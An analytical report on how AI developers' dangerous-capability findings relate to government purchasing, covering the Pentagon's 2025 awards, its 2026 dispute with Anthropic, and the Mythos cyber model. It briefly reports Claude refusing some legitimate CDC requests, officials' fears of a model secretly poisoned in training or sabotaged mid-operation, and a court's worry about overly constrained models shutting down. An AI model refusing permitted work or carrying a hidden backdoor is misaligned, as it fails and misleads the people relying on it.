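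Some governments have violated the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons program after joining the treaty, which has no inspectors to detect violations. But a developer can't openly seek such governments as customers. US law makes it a crime to knowingly help develop a biological weapon, with penalties of up to life in prison, so a sales pitch that offered the capability for use as a weapon would be evidence against the seller.

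Developers can also supply threat assessments that are useful to intelligence agencies whether or not the agencies buy access to a model. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (September 2026) covers misuse of Claude, including biological misuse, that the company had disrupted since December 2025. According to the report, Anthropic shared intelligence with authorities where appropriate. The Florida radio station WDBO reported that the cases included unnamed people trying to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. None of the biological cases involved a Mythos-class model.

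### Why hacking is different

No treaty bans hacking tools the way one bans biological weapons. The United Nations Charter and the laws of war limit cyber operations against other countries, particularly those that could kill people, but they do not forbid owning an exploit, and countries have never agreed to stop spying. In 2018 Congress affirmed the US defense secretary's authority to conduct military operations in cyberspace, including clandestine ones. The NSA collects foreign intelligence under its own authorities. The US government also has a formal procedure for deciding whether to report a newly discovered flaw to the software's maker or keep it for its own use.

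An official at Cyber Command can contract for a model that finds zero-days, but an official who asked for a model that designs germs for use in weapons would be proposing a crime. When a developer's safety report says that a model gives experts substantial help with attacks, the developer is describing a product if the attacks are cyber and a liability if they are biological.

An agency choosing a supplier would also have to take much more on trust if it relied on biological danger findings rather than cyber ones. A model that breaks into a test computer has carried out an attack, or something very close to one, and a buyer can repeat the demonstration on its own machines. In biology the model produces text, and someone must spend months in a laboratory to find out whether the text was any good. The gap between Anthropic's planning trial and the laboratory trial shows how much can go wrong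 between a written plan and the lab work.

### Where government demand appears

OpenAI came closest to combining the warning with an offer. In the June 2025 post that forecast dangerous models, it also announced a biodefense summit for government researchers and nonprofit groups to explore how its models could speed up their research. It said it was developing ways to give vetted institutions access to "maximally helpful" models for work on diagnostics and countermeasures, and that safety and security were becoming sectors that would "pencil out for investors". However, OpenAI proposed to supply defensive research and did not mention a government purchase in the post.

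The post also described work with Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, on how scientists might use AI at the bench, and support for outside researchers building biosecurity tools and tests. The Los Alamos work continued the bioscience partnership that OpenAI had promoted in 2024. It shows that a national-security laboratory wanted to understand the models, but not that the laboratory bought one because of a danger finding. The partnership began at least nine months before the first "High" label, so the label can't have prompted it.

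Anthropic's partnership with the NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency, is older still. Anthropic dates the formal arrangement to February 2024, two months before the first tests of Claude 3 Sonnet. The company does not test its models' nuclear abilities itself, and the agency gives it only general scores and guidance, to protect secrets. So the possible customer knows more about the product's dangerous abilities than the seller does, which is unusual in a sale. The United States lawfully keeps nuclear weapons and the NNSA maintains them, so no treaty like the Biological Weapons Convention would stop the agency from seeking a model that was good at nuclear weapons work. But the partnership's known product is the filter for nuclear questions.

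In 2026 OpenAI turned its offer to vetted institutions into a program. In May it argued in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* that as biological capabilities grew more powerful, those defending against biological threats would need "equally powerful tools". It expanded access to GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model introduced in April, for selected US government and allied partners in public health and biodefense. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* that the company said it had briefed the White House and several federal agencies. A danger finding could reach a buyer through this sort of contact.

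But The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reported that OpenAI would cover the costs of access. Companies often use giveaways to win later sales, but for now this one is evidence that OpenAI wanted government users, and only weak evidence that agencies wanted the model enough to pay for it. Anthropic's approach with Mythos 5.2 in November was more conventional. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that organizations doing biomedical research can apply for the version with looser biology safeguards, at a published price.

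None of these announcements mentions a biodefense contract that cites a danger finding. Such a contract may exist, since agencies rarely publish the memos that justify their purchases and some threat-assessment work is secret. The Pentagon made awards to four AI developers in the summer of 2025, within weeks of the first biological warnings, but the timing alone does not show that the awards were related to biology.

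## June and July 2025: The Pentagon's awards to four developers

On June 16, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) announced an agreement with OpenAI with a headline value of $200 million. On July 14 it announced agreements of the same size with Anthropic, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI had not published any findings of dangerous capabilities in its models, while Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because of its results on biological tests. The awards are therefore a rough test of whether publishing such findings brought in defense money.

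Most of the biological findings published in those weeks came too late to have influenced the awards. OpenAI published its forecast of "High" risk models two days after its own award, and first applied the label three days after the other awards. According to NBC News Clone's *Musk's xAI was a late addition*, an adapted copy of a July 2025 NBC News story, work on the program began in October 2024, after President Biden's memorandum on AI and national security. The article attributes that date to Glenn Parham, a technical lead for generative AI at the CDAO until March 2025. Anthropic published its results for Opus 4 before its award, but about seven months after planning began.

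### What a $200 million ceiling means

All four awards were prototype other transaction agreements, which are exempt from many ordinary purchasing rules. Under such an agreement, the company builds a prototype for the agency to try, and the agency then decides whether to continue.

*Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), from the Department of War (the Trump administration's newer name for the Defense Department), lists an OpenAI agreement with a ceiling of $200 million, the most the Pentagon may spend under it. The Pentagon legally committed $1,999,998 of that at the start. The department's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists the same two figures for Anthropic, Google and a San Francisco company called AIQ Phase LLC, which must be xAI, because the CDAO named xAI that day as its third new partner. The four ceilings add up to $800 million and the four initial commitments to just under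 $8 million, or 1%. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* pointed out that the Pentagon would spend the full $800 million only if it exercised every option.

Nine months later, on March 31, 2026, HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a procurement-data site's record of the OpenAI agreement, still showed about $2.0 million committed. Officials had extended the end date from June 2026 to June 2027 and raised the potential value by one dollar. The total committed may be incomplete because HigherGov might list further orders separately. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* reported that the four companies would compete for such orders. In February 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon ended in what Fortune (2026) called the "apparent cancellation" of the company's government contracts.

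Two million dollars was a trivial sum for OpenAI, which claimed $10 billion in annual recurring revenue at the time. A prototype agreement is more valuable for the work it can lead to, because an agency can follow it with a production contract without inviting other bidders. In one example from the June 16 notices, the Navy gave Booz Allen Hamilton a contract worth up to $96 million for wireless networks on ships, under an exception for follow-on work to prototype projects.

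The developers also offered their models to civilian agencies for almost nothing at first. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025) reported that xAI's Grok models would cost $0.42 per organization through March 2027, compared with $1 a year for ChatGPT.

The Pentagon also risked little, committing $2 million to each of four companies. Ordinary evidence that all four were among the leading developers could have been enough for an official to approve the awards, even without believing that any one of them had an extraordinary model.

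### What the Pentagon said it was buying

The Pentagon described the four purchases in nearly identical words. Each company would "develop prototype frontier AI capabilities" for national-security problems in both "warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" means the department's office work.

In its July announcement, CDAO (2025) said it wanted the companies' technology and staff to help it develop "agentic AI workflows". An agentic system carries out a task in several steps, such as finding a hotel and booking the room, instead of only answering a question. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) compared the planned agents to virtual personal assistants that take over mundane tasks. The office also had warfare in mind, saying in a statement quoted by DefenseScoop that it needed such workflows to increase "Joint Force lethality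 and enterprise efficiencies".

The main doubt inside the department was whether the models were reliable. A CDAO task force spent almost 18 months studying generative AI before endorsing it, with many precautions, in December 2024. Marine Corps guidance that fall had told staff to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use". Finding that a model had dangerous capabilities would have done little to settle doubts about its reliability.

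The July announcement mentions danger in one sentence, where the CDAO wrote that frontier AI companies "pioneer efforts to address both the potential benefits and risks" of the technology. Testing models for dangerous abilities is part of addressing risks, so officials may have had danger findings partly in mind. But they mentioned no specific result, and their praise included xAI, which had published no such findings. The sentence seems more like a courtesy to the industry than a reason for choosing these four companies.

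A few days later, NBC News asked the Pentagon about risks. Grok had recently praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The department answered that several frontier models had produced "questionable outputs", that it would manage the risks during the prototype process, and that they "did not warrant excluding use of these capabilities". Officials thus treated risk as a drawback of a model they had bought, though the risk in question was erratic behavior rather than a dangerous capability.

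### The new government products

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each launched a government product or sales program around this time. Their announcements are some of the best evidence of what the companies thought agencies wanted.

The first was Claude Gov, a set of models available only to agencies that work in classified environments. Anthropic said it had built them using feedback from government customers and that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using them. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) lists four improvements: the models refuse less when handling classified information, understand intelligence and defense documents better, know more of the languages and dialects that matter to national security, and interpret cybersecurity data better for intelligence analysis.

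A safeguard that makes a model refuse to discuss secret documents can hinder an agency's work, because analysts with the right clearance need help with those documents. By advertising fewer refusals, Anthropic was advertising looser behavior in this one area, although it said the models had gone through the same safety testing as its others. The cybersecurity item comes closest to a hacking ability, but it involves interpreting data, not breaking into systems.

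OpenAI launched OpenAI for Government on June 16, the day of its award. The program brought the company's existing public-sector work under one name and offered custom national-security models "on a limited basis". OpenAI (2025) described the Pentagon project as a way to improve administration, including health care for service members and their families, the analysis of purchasing data, and "proactive cyber defense". This description does not include the Pentagon's reference to warfighting. An OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that the company's policies still prohibited using its models to develop or use weapons.

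OpenAI also promised government customers "insight into what's coming next" so that they could plan ahead. The announcement doesn't mention findings about dangerous capabilities, though a forecast of a model's abilities could include them. A customer planning next year's software would also want such a forecast.

xAI announced Grok for Government on July 14. (The company's own page now calls it xAI for Government, but Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* preserves the original name.) xAI (2025) offered custom models for national security, engineers with security clearances, and versions that would soon run on classified networks. Google did not launch a comparable product with its award. Kelly (2025), in *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, promoted the company's AI chips, its software for building agents and its authorizations to handle secret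 and top-secret data. Neither company mentioned a dangerous capability.

Anthropic came closer than the other developers to using its knowledge of AI's dangers as a selling point. When it announced the award, it said it would work with defense experts to anticipate and reduce adversaries' uses of AI, "drawing on our advanced risk forecasting capabilities". It also said its commitments to responsible deployment, including "rigorous safety testing", made Claude "uniquely suited" to sensitive national-security work.

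A company that tests for weapons risks learns how an enemy might misuse a model, and a defense ministry could reasonably pay for that expertise. But Anthropic was offering it as a service, which is different from telling the Pentagon that Claude's dangerous abilities were a reason to buy the model. Its remark about safety testing was meant to reassure, as was its mention of British government testing a year earlier.

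### What xAI had published

The table compares what each developer or its testers had made public by the date of its award. It uses the companies' own descriptions of the work because the Pentagon's were almost the same for all four.

| Company | Public findings before the award | Ceiling | Purpose stated by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | NIST's hacking results for o1 | $200 million | Better administration and cyber defense |
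| Anthropic | NIST's results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet; could not rule out that Opus 4 would help amateurs make biological weapons | $200 million | Prototypes adapted to Pentagon data; forecasting of adversaries' uses of AI |
| Google | Some safety information about its leading models | $200 million | Cloud computing, AI chips and agents |
| xAI | No results for any Grok model | $200 million | Custom models and applications, with engineering support |

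The OpenAI and Anthropic entries give only examples of what had been published. The Google entry relies on *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025), which says that most leading developers had released some safety information about their most powerful models, although Google and OpenAI had sometimes done so late.

xAI was the exception. Nolan reported on July 17 that it had released Grok 4, like the versions before it, without disclosing any safety testing. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, complained that there was no information about Grok's safety or dangerous-capability tests, according to Futurism. Barak worked for a competitor, but an adviser to xAI confirmed part of the complaint. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results.

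In February 2025, before the award, xAI (2025) released a draft risk management framework that named several tests it planned to use for biological and hacking ability. The draft applied only to models not yet in development, and every threshold was a placeholder. For a test of practical virology skills, it gave the limit as "X% (e.g. 15%)", next to an average score of 22.1% for expert virologists. xAI intended to publish an update within three months.

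xAI published the results on August 20, five weeks after the award, in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). ailabwatch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* identified this as xAI's first model card, a report on a model's abilities and safeguards. The version of Grok 4 for software developers scored 60% on the text-only part of the virology test, and the consumer version scored 71%. On a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, they scored 47% and 44%, compared with 38.4% for human experts. Both tests measure knowledge, not laboratory work. xAI called Grok's "expert-level biology capabilities" its area of highest concern and added filters.

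The hacking results were less impressive. Grok 4 solved 43% of a set of 40 challenges, close to o1's 45% in NIST's tests, although the two teams may have set up their tests differently. Outside testers found that Grok was still worse than a human professional at carrying out an attack from start to finish.

So xAI probably had a striking finding about biological danger at about the time of the award, and published it only after the agreement was in place. The Pentagon may have seen it privately. In the February draft, xAI said it might give government agencies unredacted versions of its safety information and could reserve the full functionality of a future Grok for trusted parties and government agencies. But there is no public evidence that the CDAO received the results or relied on them.

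It is unclear how xAI came to be on the list. Parham said there had not been "a single discussion" with the company before he left in March, and that its inclusion "kind of came out of nowhere". The CDAO did not answer NBC's written questions about why it chose xAI.

Several possible explanations for xAI's award don't involve dangerous capabilities. Grok scored well on some general benchmarks, and the Pentagon may have wanted another supplier. Musk had also been an adviser to President Trump until that spring. *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk’s “Grok* (2025), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, describes her concern that Musk had received "undue consideration". Warren asked whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk while he worked for the government, but offered no proof that they had. Politics could also have hurt xAI's chances,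 since Trump had threatened in June to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*).

### What four equal awards can show

The Pentagon gave Anthropic and xAI awards with the same ceiling and the same initial commitment, to the dollar. This counts against the idea that danger findings set the size of the awards, because the published results for Anthropic's model were more alarming than those for xAI's.

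But nothing else seems to have affected the size of the awards either. Google had authorization to handle top-secret data, and Anthropic's models were already running on classified networks. xAI had not begun the government's software approval process as of March, and Parham said the process had taken OpenAI and Anthropic more than a year. The CDAO probably valued these advantages, yet it offered all four companies the same terms. It appears to have used a standard package, and the terms of a standard package don't show which of a company's qualities the buyer cared about.

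Findings of dangerous capabilities could have mattered more in determining which companies got an agreement at all. xAI got an agreement without publishing any such findings, but they may still have helped the other companies. Anthropic's safety research, for example, might have contributed to its selection.

Parham's account suggests a simpler reason for including Anthropic and OpenAI. They were older companies with long-term cloud-computing deals and established relationships with the military.

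Four awards are too few to support a statistical claim about whether findings improved a company's chances, and all four developers succeeded. A useful comparison would include developers that sought an agreement and failed. HigherGov's *HQ08832590015* lists xAI's agreement as competed but doesn't include the number of bidders or the names of any that lost. The Pentagon's scoring of the proposals would be better evidence than such a comparison.

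US Cyber Command had a more obvious use for findings about hacking than the CDAO did, and it made its own agreement with OpenAI in October 2025. HigherGov's *HB00012690001* shows that it committed $3.5 million for one year, compared with the $2 million the CDAO had committed to OpenAI. The record describes the purchase only as "AI platform training", which sounds more like teaching staff to use the software than buying a hacking tool. The agreement also came a month before the sharp rise in OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores.

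## January to September 2026: The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over terms of use

The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk less than eight months after giving the company its $200 million agreement. The two had disagreed over who decides how the military may use a model. The dispute did not concern any finding of dangerous capabilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude at the same meeting where he threatened to ban it. The lawsuits that followed made emails and internal memos public, and these show unusually clearly what a national-security buyer wants besides a capable model.

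### The two uses Anthropic refused

By January 2026, the usage policy for Claude at the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). This ruling, by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the source of most of the known facts about the dispute. In 2024, even intelligence agencies had to accept Anthropic's ban on malicious cyber operations. Anthropic had since loosened its terms for the kind of customer that evidence of a model's hacking ability might attract.

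The policy still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. In the fall of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On January 9, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in all of the department's contracts for AI services.

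Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusal in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Anthropic thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, it argued that the law had not caught up with AI. An agency may lawfully hold far more records about Americans than its analysts could read, but a model can process them all. Amodei said the limits came from the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Anthropic also said that giving them up would contradict its "deeply held values".

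Commanders already answer to the law and to elected officials, and Hegseth argued that a company that added its own limits was claiming a veto over military operations. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, but it would not let a supplier make that decision. Michael also objected on practical grounds. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception, which would be impractical for a commander during an operation.

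Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned, to one of the department's software vendors, the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon before the cut-off that the company did not object to that use. Anthropic also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it wanted different terms.

### The ultimatum and the cut-off

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the Pentagon would be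 treating Claude as a danger to its systems under the first and as essential to them under the second.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred any company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. The formal paperwork followed on March 3. On March 4, Michael, who had written the risk assessment behind the designation, emailed Amodei about a draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

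Civilian agencies obeyed quickly. The Treasury and the State Department dropped Claude, and the NNSA sent Anthropic stop-work orders despite two years of cooperation with the company on nuclear-related safety testing. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, would eliminate between half and all of its defense-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

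Accounts differ on what happened to Anthropic's existing contracts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, says the Pentagon canceled them. Government lawyers later told Lin that the company had not yet lost its federal contracts.

### Could Anthropic sabotage Claude?

Michael warned in a four-page assessment that Anthropic might disable Claude, or change its behavior, during a military operation. Anthropic answered that it gives the Pentagon a finished copy of the model, which runs on systems the company cannot access. Anthropic said it can't see users' prompts, alter the copy or shut it down, and that a new version reaches users only after the department and its cloud providers have tested and approved it.

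The government offered no evidence against this and changed its argument. Its lawyers now said the real worry was a future version that Anthropic had secretly "poisoned" in training. This argument is better because nobody can inspect a large model and list everything it will do, and tests cover only the situations that testers think of. According to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), Justice Department lawyers said at a July hearing that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them like hardware.

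But every developer's model is opaque, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other developers' models. That left distrust of Anthropic in particular, for which the evidence was mostly the company's public criticism and bargaining position.

A model can also fail a military user without sabotage, because its maker has trained it to refuse some requests. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign of malice or negligence. Still, a general who read about the incident could reasonably ask what else the model might refuse.

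### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and challenges under each go to a different court. On March 9 the company therefore sued in San Francisco and petitioned the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures on March 26. The D.C. Circuit refused to do the same on April 8 but agreed to hear the case quickly. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets AI during a war.

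Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it in public. Her evidence included Michael's assessment that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also found that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment by giving the company no notice of the accusations and no chance to answer them before the penalties began.

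She also found that Hegseth had misused the law on supply-chain risk, which Congress wrote to stop adversaries from secretly tampering with military systems. Openly insisting on a contract term is not tampering. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He never explained why milder measures would not work, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, instead of the under secretary for intelligence, as the rules required. The government conceded that no law supported the ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic.

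Lin ruled against Anthropic on some points, rejecting its claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers and ruling for several agencies that had taken only interim steps or none. She also left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier by lawful means.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one, in an opinion written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and making military operations fail (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*,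 2026). It held that the president and the defense secretary must balance such risks.

| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit majority, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law Hegseth used | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, passed in 2010 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, passed in 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes; the Pentagon had "ample support" |
| Did the Pentagon punish speech? | Yes | No; it acted over a contract term it saw as essential |
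| Did Anthropic get fair notice? | No | Yes |
| Outcome | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Her dissent evidently concerned the definition of a supply-chain risk. According to the Clearinghouse summary, she argued that Anthropic met the definition, but this is presumably an error, since that was the majority's view.

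The rulings can both take effect because they concern different laws. Under the Washington ruling, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own information systems, including where a contractor would install it. Under the San Francisco ruling, the government may not enforce Trump's order to civilian agencies or Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. The laws' wording explains part of the disagreement, since one refers to "any person" and the other to "an adversary", and an American software company fits the first description more easily. The courts also disagree about the dispute itself, which Lin saw as retaliation and the majority saw as a failed negotiation.

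### After the September ruling

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the petition argued that the majority had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

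The petition was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case. This prediction is based on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favored the executive.

Meanwhile, the designation also affects other companies. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor might well do so even where the law doesn't require it, to avoid having to prove that none of its Pentagon work involves Claude.

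### The Pentagon's other suppliers

OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the February cut-off, ABC News reported. OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. He was a competitor who had just lost a customer, so his criticism is poor evidence of how good the safeguards were, but it suggests that OpenAI had negotiated some.

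Hegseth's January order implies that OpenAI, and any other developer that signed a contract after it, accepted the "any lawful use" provision, though it does not establish the exact wording of each agreement. A developer could accept the provision and still train its model to refuse certain requests, or keep its own engineers involved in running it. These safeguards might limit the Pentagon in practice as much as Anthropic's terms would have, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy.

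Employees of rival companies OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit case *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

The Pentagon could reject Anthropic partly because it also had agreements with three other developers, made in summer 2025. Hegseth mentioned other vendors when he delivered his ultimatum. If Claude had been the only model that could do the work, he would have had more reason to compromise or to use the Defense Production Act.

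### Why a good model was not enough

Military planners need to know that a tool will work when they need it and do what they ask. They may value a more capable model that might refuse an order less than a weaker one that won't. Greater capability may also lead them to demand more control, because a refusal does more damage when an operation depends heavily on the model. An impressive hacking result could therefore make an agency want a model and also make it less willing to let the developer set the terms of use.

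The dispute also bears on whether Anthropic uses alarm to sell to the government. Anthropic gave up Pentagon business, at least for a time, to keep two restrictions that it justified partly by its model's weaknesses. A company interested only in defense sales would probably have accepted the terms. Michael suspected a different commercial motive and accused Anthropic of exploiting the negotiations for "public relations". The government noted that the company's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because her order was already blocking the measures by then. Anthropic's reasons for refusing these contract terms are little evidence of why it publishes results on hacking or biology.

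The Pentagon still wanted Claude when it declared Anthropic a risk. In his announcement, Hegseth required the company to keep supplying it for up to six months, and in April the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using Mythos.

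## April 2026: What Anthropic reported about Mythos and how far it held up

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company's lawsuits over the Pentagon's supply-chain risk designation were still in progress. An intelligence agency can lawfully buy the ability to find and exploit such flaws, unlike the abilities described in the biological findings. Over the next seven months, outsiders were able to check much of what Anthropic had claimed.

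### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that in a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, "many of them critical", including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company concluded that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws.

Anthropic gave three examples. The first was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The second was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. In the third, the model combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Maintainers had fixed all of these flaws before the announcement.

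For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that is computed from a document but doesn't reveal its contents. When Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company hasn't changed the text. Withholding the details protects users while a flaw is still open, but in April outsiders had to take most of the "thousands" on trust.

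Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, its next-best model, then about two months old. It reported a substantial gain on CyberGym, a test in which a model must crash a program using a description of a known flaw. On another test, which required complete attacks, Mythos Preview later finished 29.2% of runs and Opus 4.8, a newer model from Anthropic's separate Opus line, finished 16.6%, according to figures collected in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

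Anthropic attributed the hacking ability to the model's general skill at programming and reasoning, and said the model also scored highest of any on several ordinary coding tests. Buyers attracted by the coding scores would therefore have asked for the same model as buyers attracted by the hacking result.

### The restricted release

Anthropic gave chosen organizations access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. The project began with 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software.

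Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source organizations. After the free period, participants would pay $25 for each million tokens (short pieces of text) they put into the model and $125 for each million it produced. The restriction was a precaution, but it also gave Anthropic a list of large organizations that had tried the product and might later pay for it.

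Anthropic's main worry was the model's ability to build exploits. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call this ability a "step-change" and one of the primary reasons for the careful rollout. They were most concerned in internal testing that the model could turn flaws into attack components and then combine those components into a complete attack.

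Anthropic said it eventually wanted to offer models of this class widely, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output. It also published a 244-page safety report, its first for a model it was not selling commercially, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that OpenAI was finishing a similar model that it would also restrict to a small set of companies.

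Anthropic widened access over the year. In June it added about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In August it put the model's successor into a security product and announced a $35 million fund for open-source software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). In October it moved Glasswing's members into one of three access tiers that security professionals could apply for.

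### What Anthropic told governments

In the April announcement, Anthropic also warned that AI hacking could "empower adversaries of the United States and its allies", and named China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of attacks on civilian infrastructure and military readiness. It argued that the new capabilities made it more important for the United States and its allies to stay well ahead in AI. It disclosed that it had been in "ongoing discussions with US government officials" about the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities".

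By Anthropic's account, officials learned of the finding before the public did, though the company did not name them or their agencies. The word "offensive" goes further than the company's 2025 marketing to government, where the closest thing to hacking was interpreting cybersecurity data.

Officials also need to know how a model attacks before they can prepare defenses, and Anthropic offered to help with "assessing and mitigating" risks. It did not offer in the announcement to sell Mythos to an agency. I think the passage is good evidence that Anthropic wanted the government's attention, but weak evidence that it wanted a sale. Several agencies did seek the model that spring.

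### From a suspected flaw to a fix

A finding starts when the model reads a program's code and guesses that some unusual input would make the program malfunction. The model then tries to demonstrate the problem on a test copy. If the copy crashes or exposes something it should protect, the result is evidence that a person can check.

Someone else repeats the demonstration and judges how severe the flaw is, which depends on whether an attacker could reach the faulty code in normal use and what the attacker would gain. If the maintainers agree, they write and release a fix, which users then have to install.

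Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a "candidate" as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produces, before anyone has checked it. Six outside security firms reproduce some of the candidates, rate them and write reports for the maintainers. The table shows how many open-source findings had reached each stage. The November figures are from Anthropic's dashboard (2026), and most of the May figures are from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*.

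| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | About 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

The May figure for reviewed findings is calculated from the 90.8% confirmation rate at the time. All the November counts include findings by other Claude models as well as Mythos Preview.

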